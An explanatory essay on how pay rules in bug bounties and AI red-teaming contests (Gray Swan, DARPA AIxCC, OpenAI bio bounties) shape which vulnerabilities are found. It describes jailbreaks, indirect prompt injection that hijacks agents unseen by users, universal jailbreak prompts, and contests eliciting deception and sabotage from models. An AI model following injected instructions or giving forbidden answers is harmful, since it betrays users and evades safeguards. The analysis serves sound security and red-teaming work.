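# How paying for breadth changes which AI vulnerabilities are found

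## How findings are bought, and what a list of findings represents

A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to reward outsiders who find and report security flaws in its products. The reward is usually money, though *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) notes that it can be something else, such as the chance to learn. An AI red-teaming contest applies the idea to AI systems over a fixed period. The organiser names the models and the misbehaviour that entrants should try to provoke, and those who succeed share the prizes. Both produce a list of findings. Developers use the list to decide what to repair, and outsiders tend to read it as a picture of where the system is weak.

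Many organisers pay extra for a set of findings that covers many kinds of weakness. This could draw effort away from the weaknesses that attackers use most or that do the most harm. Whether it does depends on what the list of findings represents.

### Payment, judging and duplicates

Companies run bounties themselves or through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which receive the reports and help to sort them. According to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), HackerOne had over 1,400 participating organisations and 450,000 registered hackers, and had paid out more than $62 million. Pay normally rises with the flaw's severity. An employee of the paying company often judges the submissions. At GitHub, which hosts software projects, a security engineer reviews every one.

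A searcher is anyone who looks for weaknesses for pay, whether a bounty hunter, a contest entrant or an automated system. A finding is a weakness that a searcher has reported and a judge has accepted. Much of what searchers submit is never accepted. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its bounty for open-source software after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions. Google had already warned in March that such reports included hallucinated and low-impact bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

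Contests differ in who pays and who judges. In March and April 2025 Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran one on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which sets out the rules, lists a prize pool of $171,800 from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rules barred automation tools, so entrants attacked anonymised models by hand. A panel of AI judges gave an instant verdict on each attempt, and entrants could appeal to human experts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the results, explains that new target behaviours were released in four waves. Gray Swan has since held a similar contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Several AI developers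 are now sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in production use.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so AI contests also have to decide how reliably an attack must work to count. At the DEF CON security conference in 2024, organisers counted behaviour as a flaw only if it significantly violated the model card, the document that describes how the model and its safeguards should behave. According to CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, entrants also had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad output. Human judges spent the weekend checking the reports one by one.

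Bounties and contests differ most over duplicates. In a bounty, 30–40% of submissions repeat a flaw that someone else has already reported, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition*, and only the first report earns anything. That leaves open what makes two reports the same. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* recommends one reward per repair, and works through three cases:

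- A searcher reports ten places where hostile input can alter a database query (SQL injection). Each probably needs its own repair, so the searcher has up to ten findings.
- A searcher reports 15 pages on which an attacker's script could run in a visitor's browser (cross-site scripting). The reports trace back to three page parameters, so the likely count is three.
- A searcher reports 50 pages that accept forged requests from a logged-in user's browser (cross-site request forgery). The application has no protection against this anywhere, and one change would probably fix all 50. That makes one finding.

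Across the three cases, request forgery makes up two-thirds of the 75 reports but only one of the 14 findings. HackerOne's standard is instead to pay the first three reports of a systemic flaw in full and then add a single discretionary bonus. The Gray Swan contest counted at most one success per entrant in each cell, meaning each combination of model and behaviour. If two hundred entrants succeeded in the same cell with the same trick, the contest recorded two hundred successes, whereas a bounty would have paid the first and closed the rest. The counting rule can therefore make a category look large or small even before any bonus is considered.

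### Weaknesses, attacks and categories

The US non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of mistake that make software products insecure. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to do damage. For example, failing to check who is asking before deleting a file is a weakness, and the spot in one version of one product where a stranger can delete your files is a vulnerability. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that once a vulnerability is public, it gets its own identifier in a separate register. By MITRE's count, the CWE held 943 weaknesses in 2025.

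Here, a category is any class in an organiser's list of weaknesses or harms. In a software bounty, it might be a single CWE entry, such as cross-site scripting. In an AI contest, it might be data leaks or forbidden actions. MITRE uses the word more narrowly, to mean a heading that groups related entries but is not itself a weakness.

The common terms for language model vulnerabilities describe attacks more often than underlying mistakes. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, includes a category called misuse violations, which jailbreaks fit. Cisco's summary of the taxonomy gives the example of an attacker who prompts a model directly to bypass its defences and obtain harmful output. A prompt injection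 targets the application built around the model. The attacker inserts instructions into the text that the model receives, and the model follows them against the wishes of the application's developer or user.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types those instructions in, while in an indirect one, the attacker puts them in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a code repository. NIST also calls indirect prompt injection agent hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that users tend to look only at an agent's final response, so an agent can carry out a harmful action without the victim noticing if that response gives no hint of it.

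These attacks are not clearly separated. The software list has an entry for prompt injection, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, which covers applications whose prompts leave the model unable to tell a user's text from the developer's directives. According to a note on the entry, indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause. A contest organiser could reasonably put all three attacks in one category or give each its own. An entrant who demonstrates each attack once would cover one category under the first scheme and three under the second for the same work, so any rule that pays for breadth depends partly on an arbitrary choice of categories.

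### Three distributions

The findings on a list are distributed over categories, such as data leaks and forbidden actions. This distribution is easy to confuse with the distribution of weaknesses in the system, including those nobody has found, or with the distribution of attacks that people actually make. To see how much the three can differ, suppose a company offers an assistant that reads email and can make payments, and searchers spend 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses in it.

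| Category | Weaknesses that exist | Hours of search | Findings per 100 hours | Findings | Attacks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 60 | 700 | 6 | 42 | 200 |
| Data leaks | 60 | 200 | 5 | 10 | 700 |
| Forbidden actions | 80 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

All 54 findings are true, but they overrepresent harmful text, which makes up 78% of the findings but only 30% of the weaknesses and 20% of the attacks. Forbidden actions are the most common type of weakness but are almost absent from the list.

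The findings column follows from the two columns before it. Write $e_c$ for the hours that searchers spend on category $c$ and $y_c$ for the accepted findings they get per hour there. Then the number of findings is

$$n_c = e_c \times y_c$$

The straight line is a simplification, since the easy findings come first and yields then fall, but it is enough to show that the list can change while the system stays the same. Suppose a new pay rule moves the hours from 700, 200 and 100 to 400, 300 and 300. The findings become 24, 15 and 6. Someone comparing the two lists would see that findings of forbidden actions had tripled, and might wrongly conclude that the assistant had become less safe.

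Individual researchers have changed real vulnerability records in this way. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), written by maintainers of two large vulnerability databases, describes how one researcher with a rudimentary but effective method caused a significant spike in recorded flaws in the handling of file shortcuts in August 2008. It also describes a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, then stopped because keeping the details private gave his new business an edge. The flaws still existed after he stopped publishing them. His case is one anecdote, but it is close to the question of pay because the public record changed when his commercial interest did.

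A list of findings reflects how easily each weakness is found, as well as how much effort went into looking. MITRE's *Supplemental Details*, on its 2022 ranking of software weaknesses, says that researchers and their tools are very good at finding some weaknesses and struggle with others, which the ranking then under-represents. When request forgery rose to near the top of the 2024 ranking, the interviewee in Help Net Security's *Inside the 2024 CWE Top 25* could only suggest possible reasons: more attention from researchers, better detection, or more adversaries. Either of the first two could raise a weakness's rank without any change in the software. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* also shows that reports and known attacks can differ, with cross-site scripting ranked first among publicly reported weaknesses but tenth among those that attackers are known to have exploited.

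One experiment with AI systems bears on this, although it varied instructions, not pay. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five real sets of red-teaming instructions and rewrote each for three domains of harm at three levels of detail. One language model then used the resulting 45 versions to attack five target models, one of which was a copy of itself. Each attempt consisted of one attack prompt and the target's reply, and it counted as a success if a judge model scored the reply at least 6 out of 10 for harmful compliance. Of about 20,800 usable attempts, 18.3% succeeded when the instructions named only a broad domain of harm, 16.1% when they named a subdomain, and 17.3% when they added one specific harm.

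Some differences were larger than those averages suggest. For physical harm on one heavily guarded model, going from the broad domain to a specific harm cut the success rate from 13.9% to 5.3%. Across the whole study, the domain of harm affected the results nearly as much as the choice of model, with switching domains shifting the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 and switching models by about 1.31.

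The design gave every version the same number of attacks, so the result is about yield for a fixed amount of effort, whereas pay mainly affects how many hours searchers work. The attackers were also language models, and human searchers may respond more or less to wording than they did.

### Why organisers pay for breadth

A coverage bonus is any pay rule that pays more for a finding in a category that the searcher has not yet covered, or that no one has. Gray Swan's contest included one, a $300 prize for the first entrant to break a given model on all of a wave's behaviours. Under flat pay, every accepted finding earns the same, whatever its category.

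The argument for such a bonus is that under flat pay, a searcher who knows one technique well earns most by repeating it wherever it works, as does everyone else who knows it. *Observations From an Online Security Competition* links the heavy competition in bounties to this kind of crowding, with hunters rushing to new programmes and favouring higher payouts and easier bugs. The organiser's reviewers then read many reports of the same flaw, while searchers spend little time on the harder categories.

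Those neglected categories also make a list of findings harder to interpret. If the list contains no forbidden actions, perhaps the system resists them, or perhaps nobody tried to elicit them. As Feffer and colleagues write, an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". A bonus for findings in neglected categories encourages people to search there, which makes a lack of findings somewhat more informative. But people who search and find nothing earn nothing, so the organiser also needs a record of who searched where.

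OpenAI's 2025 contest on two of its open-weight models went beyond rewarding breadth by offering a $500,000 prize pool for "novel" vulnerabilities, ones nobody had identified before. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but found the emphasis on novelty troubling because it passed over commonly raised concerns such as misinformation and child sexual abuse material. Weedon also asked what developers already know about and are "choosing not to address".

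### Distorted relative to what?

Weedon and the organisers both complain about lopsided attention, but they measure it against different things. In the invented assistant, after the new pay rule changes how the hours are spent, forbidden actions make up 13% of the findings. That is still far below their 40% share of existing weaknesses, but slightly above their 10% share of attacks.

Neither standard fully meets a defender's needs. A representative sample of existing weaknesses would help someone estimate how sound the system is overall, but nobody knows the total number of weaknesses. A language model probably has no definite total, because endless rewordings of a prompt may all work. Matching the attacks is more practical, but it gives a hundred minor attacks a hundred times the weight of one ruinous attack.

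The defender wants another hour of search to reduce harm. A category's harm weight is the expected harm averted by one more finding in that category. It depends on threat frequency (how often real attackers use that category of weakness) and on the damage each attack does. Distortion is the gap between the search effort that a pay rule induces and the effort that would avert the most expected harm.

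On this measure, the same bonus can be a success or a mistake, depending on how much harm each kind of finding averts. Suppose that one more finding averts $1,000 of expected harm for harmful text, $8,000 for data leaks and $50,000 for forbidden actions, because fraudulent payments are so costly. The original hours avert $222,000 of harm, and the new hours avert $444,000 with nine fewer findings. Now suppose that payments are capped at trivial sums, so a finding about forbidden actions averts only $2,000, while harmful text is dangerous enough that a finding there averts $10,000. The original hours then avert $504,000 and the new ones $372,000. The searchers, the pay rule and both lists of findings are the same in the two cases, so we can't tell from the lists alone whether the bonus was a good idea.

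## The pay rules that reward breadth

A coverage bonus influences searchers by changing how much they will earn for the next finding. Organisers can make that amount depend on earlier findings in several ways.

### What one more finding earns

In the earlier example of the invented assistant, one entrant has four accepted findings of harmful text, two of data leaks and none of forbidden actions. The table shows hypothetical payments for a seventh finding.

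| Pay rule | Fifth finding of harmful text | First finding of forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay: $100 per finding | $100 | $100 |
| Multiplier: flat pay times (1 + 0.25 for each category covered) | $150 | $325 |
| Per cell: $100 for the entrant's first success in each cell | $0 in an old cell, $100 in a new one | $100 |
| Complete set: $400 for covering all three categories | $0 | $400 |
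| Novelty: $100 divided by the number of findings in the category, counting the new one | $20 | $100 |

The multiplier raises the pay for old findings as well as the new one. With six findings, the entrant earns $600 times 1.5, or $900. If the seventh is the entrant's first finding of forbidden actions, the total rises to $700 times 1.75, or $1,225. Of the extra $325, $150 comes from the higher multiplier on the six earlier findings.

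Paying per cell rewards a different kind of breadth. Under this rule, which Gray Swan used to count successes, an entrant who uses one trick on ten models can fill ten cells while staying within the category of harmful text.

A complete-set prize pays only when a participant has a finding in every category. If there were four categories instead of three, the first finding of forbidden actions would earn nothing, and the whole $400 would depend on a finding in the fourth category. Gray Swan's $300 prize also paid only for a complete set.

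Under novelty pay, the reward depends on whose earlier findings count. If the organiser counts everyone's, a fifth finding of harmful text may earn far less than $20 in a crowded contest, and others may already have reported findings in a category that is new to the entrant. An ordinary bug bounty is an extreme case because it usually pays nothing for duplicates, but it compares individual flaws, so it gives entrants no reason to change category.

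Organisers can also ask judges to score each finding on breadth, among other qualities. This rule isn't in the table because the amount paid depends on the judges.

None of these rules ties pay to harm by itself. The organiser has to do that separately, by choosing which categories count or by paying more for severe findings.

### The AI Cyber Challenge semifinal

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used a multiplier in its AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), in which teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. For the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) ran nearly 40 of these systems on the same five projects, which included the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in each project, so, unlike the organiser of a bounty, they knew roughly what was there to find.

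DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) defines a team's score as a product:

$$\text{Score} = DM \times AM \times f$$

The base score $f$ combines points for vulnerabilities found with points for patches (repairs), and gives patches more weight. The accuracy multiplier $AM$ falls as a team sends in more wrong or duplicate reports. The diversity multiplier $DM$ is the coverage bonus:

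$$DM = 1 + \frac{\log(1+d)}{2\log(1+A)} + \frac{\log(1+p)}{2\log(1+A)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of CWE classes in which the team has found at least one vulnerability, $p$ is the number in which it has patched at least one, and $A$ is the number of classes available. A second vulnerability in the same class does not change $DM$.

The guide's example has seven classes. The first class discovered adds 0.167 to the multiplier, the second 0.098, the third 0.069, down to 0.032 for the seventh. Patching follows the same schedule, so a team that finds and patches something in each of the seven classes doubles its score.

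Suppose two teams have each found and patched vulnerabilities in three of the seven classes, which gives both a multiplier of 1.67. The weaker team has a base score of 5 and the stronger team has 20. Suppose also that finding and patching one more vulnerability adds one point to the base score. This simplifies the real formula, in which discovery points count for less as they add up. If the new vulnerability is in a class they have already covered, both teams gain 1.67 points. If it is in a fourth class, the multiplier on their whole base score also rises to 1.77, so the weaker team gains 2.31 points and the stronger team gains 3.92. That is 39% more than the weaker team would gain from a class it had already covered, and 135% more for the stronger team.

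The rule gives teams with the fewest findings the least reason to branch out, which is strange for one meant to get neglected vulnerability classes searched. The logarithm only partly offsets this by shrinking the bonus for each additional class. A team with one base point gets a bonus of 0.33 points for the first class it finds and patches, while a team with 20 base points gets 1.28 points for its seventh.

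The multiplier also favours generalists over specialists. A team with 12 base points from two classes scores 18.3, while a team with 12 base points from six classes scores 23.2. The specialist would need about 27% more base points to match the generalist's score.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), the first draft of the rules, says the multiplier was meant to reward systems that could handle many vulnerability classes and several programming languages. DARPA did not score languages directly because its intuition was that classes cluster by language. Cross-site scripting, for example, is more common in PHP than in C. So the multiplier measured a system's versatility, and DARPA did not present it as a way to steer search towards the worst threats.

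The scoring reflected threats only through its list of eligible classes, which the draft limited to MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Within that list, every vulnerability earned the same number of points, however often attackers exploited its class. DARPA said it used flat points to keep the scoring neutral and to mimic how people evaluate vulnerabilities in the real world. The second reason is hard to accept because bounties normally pay more for severe flaws. A team could gain as much from reaching a rarely exploited class as a heavily exploited one, if both were new to the team.

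The classes also overlap. Trail of Bits, a security company that was entering the competition, noted in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* that three entries on MITRE's list could all correctly describe one vulnerability: writing outside a memory buffer, reading outside it, and the broader entry for any operation outside it. Trail of Bits was mainly worried that the scoring software would reject valid reports for naming the wrong entry. The overlap is also a problem for a bonus that counts classes, because someone has to decide whether such a flaw covers one class or three. DARPA grouped out-of-bounds reads and writes together on its semifinal results page.

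### Dropping the multiplier

DARPA removed the diversity multiplier for the 2025 final, so another finding in an old class earned as much as one in a new class. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gave up to 2 points for a proof that a vulnerability existed and up to 6 for a patch. Both lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. Teams could earn more by judging bug reports correctly and by linking the proof, patch and report for the same flaw.

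DARPA appears to have published no reason for the change. Its announcement of the new scoring (DARPA, 2025) covers the heavier weight on patches and the reward for speed, but not the multiplier. According to the guide, scoring should reflect a system's real-world value rather than "competition-specific achievements", and the guide's list of qualities to reward no longer includes a broad range of vulnerability classes. Perhaps DARPA reasoned that software maintainers benefit from each repair and get nothing extra when the same system has also repaired a different kind of flaw elsewhere, but this is a guess.

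Teams still earned badges for breadth, but the badges carried no points. Carney's award slides, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, credit Trail of Bits with a "Cornucopia" badge for scoring in 20 CWE classes. FuzzingBrain, which placed fourth, reports earning two breadth badges for covering more than ten classes.

The organisers could safely stop paying for breadth because they chose which vulnerabilities to plant. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final based on the competition's own records, lists 63 planted vulnerabilities of 34 CWE types. A team that found as many as it could would end up with a varied list. An ordinary bounty can't guarantee that variety, because the flaws are already in the product and nobody chose the mix.

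The same list can be used to check DARPA's intuition about languages. Of the 34 types, 16 occur in C projects and 19 in Java projects, with only one in both, so the types do separate the two languages well. But the semifinal's formula, applied to these 34 types, would have been a weak incentive to work on both. A team that found and patched all 16 C types and nothing in Java would have received a multiplier of 1.80 out of a possible 2.

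The discovery bonus would also have depended on how flaws were labelled. Three flaws in one Java library for compressed files each have the same three labels for path traversal, a weakness that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. If every label counted as a class, a team whose first finding was one of these flaws would have received twice the bonus of a team whose first finding had a single label.

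Flat pay can reward the same mistake several times. Five of the final's 63 vulnerabilities were one mistake repeated at different points in a long function of another project, a networking program. Each counted as a separate vulnerability, so five proofs could earn up to 10 points. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five places with one patch. Bugcrowd advises one reward per repair, which would make the five a single finding. Other systems missed points because their software for removing duplicates treated the five as one. A class multiplier would have added its bonus only to the first, but the other four would still have earned their ordinary points.

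### Comparing the two rounds

Teams did much better in the final than in the semifinal. According to Carney, they found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities in the semifinal and patched 15. In the final they found 54 of 63 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which corrects the total from 70 to 63.

The teams' success also became more even across kinds of weakness. In the semifinal, DARPA sorted the classes of weakness into eight groups. The four for C were out-of-bounds reads and writes, integer overflow, use of memory after its release, and null pointer errors. The four for Java were path traversal, command injection, unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), and server-side request forgery (making a server send requests on an attacker's behalf). Of the 15 patches in the semifinal, 11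 were for C. In the final, DARPA found similar success rates in both languages. Teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 12 of them in Java, compared with one in the semifinal, which was in C.

So results became broader after the reward for breadth had gone. It is tempting to conclude that the multiplier was useless, but too much else changed at the same time:

- **Targets:** Of the semifinal's five projects, only the document parser Apache Tika appears among the final's scored projects.
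- **Resources:** In the semifinal each system had four hours per challenge and $100 to spend on commercial AI models, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*. For the final, Zhang and colleagues report six or twelve hours per challenge, and a budget per team of $50,000 for language models and $85,000 for computing. Teams could also use custom models, and a year of progress had improved the commercial ones.
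- **Other rules:** In the semifinal a team could patch only vulnerabilities that it had found itself. In the final it could submit a patch without a proof.
- **Entrants:** Only the seven best teams from the semifinal took part.

Any versatility these seven teams showed in the final may not be a result of flat pay, because they had designed their systems while the multiplier was in force and had qualified under it. According to DARPA, a place in the final required finds in more than one class. If the multiplier had led teams to build more versatile systems, they could have carried that versatility into the final.

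The improvement in Java also has a more direct explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing, the standard technique of running a program on many varied inputs to make it crash. On its own, fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted C vulnerabilities but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The teams' systems found 14 Java vulnerabilities and 8 C vulnerabilities that fuzzing had missed, which Zhang and colleagues largely credit to language models. Better models and bigger budgets for using them would have helped most in Java, where fuzzing was weak, whatever the pay rule.

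Even within the final, results by class are hard to interpret because systems kept breaking down. Two of the top three teams' systems stopped working partway through. The organisers released all but one of the Java vulnerabilities in the first two of seven phases, when most systems were still running, but released many of the C vulnerabilities later. A class that appeared late could look difficult just because fewer systems were running. The winning team's system was also unavailable for every challenge from one Java project.

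Some difficulties seem to come from the class of vulnerability itself. Zhang and colleagues separately gave two patching agents the exact input that triggered each vulnerability. For seven Java vulnerabilities, neither these agents nor any team produced a valid patch. Four of the seven were infinite loops, which leave little trace of where the program went wrong. A bonus for covering infinite loops would have had to be large to justify the effort.

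Breadth does not seem to have settled the final ranking. Zhang and colleagues name stability and accuracy as the deciding factors. Only 8.7 points separated second place from third, and third-placed Theori lost 16.3 to penalties for inaccurate submissions. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, says that other teams also covered the classes well, and credits its own rank to linking proofs with correct patches. This result is expected when breadth earns no points, so it is weak evidence of what the multiplier did a year earlier. To measure the multiplier's effect, DARPA would have needed two comparable groups of teams preparing for the same challenges under different rules.

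### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI runs bounties with a narrower meaning of breadth. It asks for a universal attack, which is one template that works almost unchanged across many behaviours or models. In these bounties, the behaviours are answers to a fixed set of dangerous questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions on biological and chemical safety. The first entrant to get answers to all ten with a single prompt, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation, would earn $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI could also choose to give smaller awards for partial success.

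Both prizes required answers to all ten questions, so an entrant with nine was guaranteed nothing. Answering the questions with ten different prompts earned $15,000 less than answering them all with one prompt, although the coverage was the same. That difference, which was most of the top prize, rewarded finding a single attack that worked across questions.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the set to five questions, all on biology, and kept the $25,000 prize for a single prompt. It dropped the listed prize for using several prompts, leaving only discretionary awards for anyone whose prompt did not work on all five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A shorter set is easier to complete, all else being equal, but the models and their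 safeguards also changed, so the terms alone are not enough to tell whether the prize became easier to win.

This design avoids the main danger of a coverage bonus, which is that it can draw searchers away to trivial categories. Every question concerns weapons that could kill large numbers of people. OpenAI judged harm when it chose the domain, and asked for breadth only within it.

The rule can still misdirect effort within the domain. An entrant is guaranteed no payment for a prompt that reliably gets an answer to the most dangerous question but fails on the other four, yet that one answer may be all that a particular attacker lacks. The argument for the rule is that planning an attack probably takes many answers, and a universal prompt lets someone keep asking without devising a new trick each time. Which consideration matters more depends on the questions and on how much each answer would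 help an attacker. Outsiders have little evidence for judging this, because OpenAI puts all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

### Breadth as a judge's mark

In OpenAI's 2025 contest on gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models, a panel of experts from several AI labs judged breadth. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the criteria included severity of harm, breadth of harm, novelty and reproducibility. OpenAI invited entrants to look for weaknesses including deception, sabotage, data theft and misuse of tools.

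Breadth of harm could mean the number of people a weakness might affect or the number of kinds of harm it makes possible. Either way, it is a property of a single finding. An entrant whose first finding concerned deception would therefore neither lose marks for breadth of harm by submitting a second on deception nor gain any by switching to sabotage. A coverage bonus, by contrast, depends on how a finding relates to the others on the list.

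A mark like this can still favour broad weaknesses over dangerous ones. Suppose judges mark each of the four qualities out of ten and add the marks. A severe but narrow weakness might get 9 for severity and 2 for breadth, while a mild but widespread one gets 4 and 9. If both get 5 for novelty and 8 for reproducibility, the mild weakness wins by 26 to 24. Doubling the weight on severity puts the severe weakness ahead, 33 to 30. Unlike DARPA's flat points, this scheme does count harm, and the organiser can adjust its weight.

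Novelty is the criterion closest to a coverage bonus, since it lowers the pay for what people have found before. But the novelty Weedon describes is relative to public knowledge, not to the entrant's other submissions. Someone who found several new ways to make the model deceive its users could submit them all as novel and never look at another category.

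## How a searcher divides effort under each rule

The earlier example of the invented assistant left out how yields fall as searchers use up the easy findings. A model that includes this decline can predict where a searcher will look under a given pay rule and how much harm the search will prevent.

### Hours follow the square of pay

Suppose one searcher has $T$ hours and wants to earn as much as possible. Spending $e_i$ hours on category $i$ produces $a_i\sqrt{e_i}$ findings, where $a_i$ is higher in categories where findings come easily. Because of the square root, four times the hours bring only twice the findings. Each finding in category $i$ earns $p_i$, so the searcher's income is

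$$\sum_i p_i a_i \sqrt{e_i}$$

One more hour in category $i$ adds about $p_i a_i / (2\sqrt{e_i})$ to this. If that amount were higher in one category than in another, the searcher could earn more by moving an hour there. At the best split it must therefore be equal everywhere, which makes $\sqrt{e_i}$ proportional to $p_i a_i$ and gives

$$e_i = T \times \frac{(p_i a_i)^2}{\sum_j (p_j a_j)^2}$$

Doubling the pay in one category quadruples the hours a searcher spends on it relative to the others. If the pay doubles in every category, the hours spent on each stay the same, because the total number of hours is fixed.

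Suppose the searcher has 84 hours, and $a$ is 4 for harmful text, 2 for data leaks and 1 for forbidden actions. Under flat pay, the searcher spends 64 hours on harmful text, 16 on data leaks and 4 on forbidden actions, a ratio of 16 to 4 to 1. These hours produce 32, 8 and 2 findings respectively.

Now suppose the organiser pays 1 for a finding of harmful text, 2 for a data leak and 4 for a forbidden action. These fixed prices are a simple stand-in for a coverage bonus, since they pay most where findings are scarcest. Pay multiplied by ease is now 4 in every category, so the searcher spends 28 hours on each. The searcher finds about 21 cases of harmful text, 11 data leaks and 5 forbidden actions, for a total of 37, down from 42.

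Searchers respond more strongly to pay when returns diminish slowly. If findings grew with the 0.8th power of hours instead of the square root, hours would be proportional to the fifth power of $p_i a_i$, and flat pay would put 81 of the 84 hours into harmful text. If findings grew with the cube root, harmful text would get 57 hours. An organiser who doesn't know how quickly returns diminish in a category can't predict how much a bonus will change the way searchers divide their hours.

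### The same bonus in two worlds

If each category $i$ has harm weight $w_i$, the search averts total harm $\sum_i w_i a_i \sqrt{e_i}$, which is the searcher's income with harm weights in place of prices. If the organiser sets pay in proportion to harm weight, a searcher who maximises income also maximises harm averted. This result requires a single searcher and harm weights that don't change when defenders make repairs and attackers adapt, but it doesn't depend on the square root.

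In the first world in the table below, all harm weights are equal. In the second, a finding about forbidden actions averts eight times as much harm as any other.

| Pay per finding (text, leaks, actions) | Hours | Findings | Harm averted, weights 1, 1, 1 | Harm averted, weights 1, 1, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (flat) | 64, 16, 4 | 42 | 42 | 56 |
| 1, 2, 4 (breadth) | 28, 28, 28 | 37 | 37 | 74 |
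| 1, 1, 8 | 16, 4, 64 | 28 | 28 | 84 |

In the first world, flat pay is ideal, and under breadth pay the searcher achieves about an eighth less than they could. In the second world, breadth pay is much better than flat pay but falls short of the maximum of 84, because the searcher spends 28 hours on data leaks when 4 would be enough. Of the three rules, the one that works best in the second world produces the fewest findings.

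With the first two weights at 1, breadth pay does better than flat pay when a finding about forbidden actions averts more than about 2.5 times as much harm as the others. To choose between these two rules, the organiser only needs to know whether the harm weight is above or below about 2.5.

### Distortion as an angle

Substituting the searcher's hours into the formula for harm averted, and dividing by the most that any division of the same hours could achieve, gives

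$$\frac{\sum_i (p_i a_i)(w_i a_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i a_i)^2}} = \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between two arrows, one with coordinates $p_i a_i$ and the other with $w_i a_i$. The first arrow shows the direction of the searcher's effort under the pay rule, and the second shows the direction the organiser would prefer. If they line up, the cosine is 1 and the result is the best possible. In the second world, the angle is 48 degrees under flat pay, which achieves 67% of the best result, and 28 degrees under breadth pay, which achieves 88%.

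Economists reached this picture while studying bonuses at work. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts that reward something other than what the employer wants generally fall short of the ideal, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. In a 2002 paper on distortion and risk, he proposed the cosine as a measure of how well the rewarded thing matches the employer's aim.

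Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, worked out how the cosine relates to the surplus, which is the employer's benefit minus the worker's cost. In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, and the cost of each task rises with the square of the effort. The employer pays a fixed amount plus a share of one imperfect performance measure. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the surplus is the squared cosine times the best possible surplus.

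The cosine is squared because the worker in Budde's model also decides how much to work in total. The same squaring applies in the search model if each extra hour costs the searcher the same amount and the organiser sets the overall level of pay optimally. Badly aimed hours are worth less, so the organiser also does best to buy fewer of them. In the second world, flat pay then achieves only 44% of the best surplus, and breadth pay 78%. Misdirected pay therefore loses a larger share of the surplus in a bounty that people can join or leave at will than in a team whose hours are already fixed.

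Budde also found that the angle between pay and aims can overstate the loss when tasks complement each other. In one example, the employer values only the first of two tasks, but the measure rewards both equally. This mismatch loses half the surplus if the tasks are independent. If work on each task makes the other easier, it loses only a quarter, because even an ideally paid worker would do some of the second task. Similarly, someone who learns to plant instructions in an email for an AI agent to read has probably learned something about planting them in a web page. A bonus that splits effort between such closely related categories does less damage than the simple model predicts.

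### What the organiser can't measure

So far the organiser could pay any price for any kind of finding. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask what happens when an employer can measure some parts of a job much better than others. They assume that a worker divides one pool of attention among tasks, that the burden on the worker depends only on the total, and that pay is a linear function of noisy measurements. They prove that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it for attention. Their example is teachers who earn bonuses for test scores, who may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking because no test measures them.

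In the extreme case, a homeowner can easily measure a contractor's punctuality but not how carefully they work, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to stop paying attention to care, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

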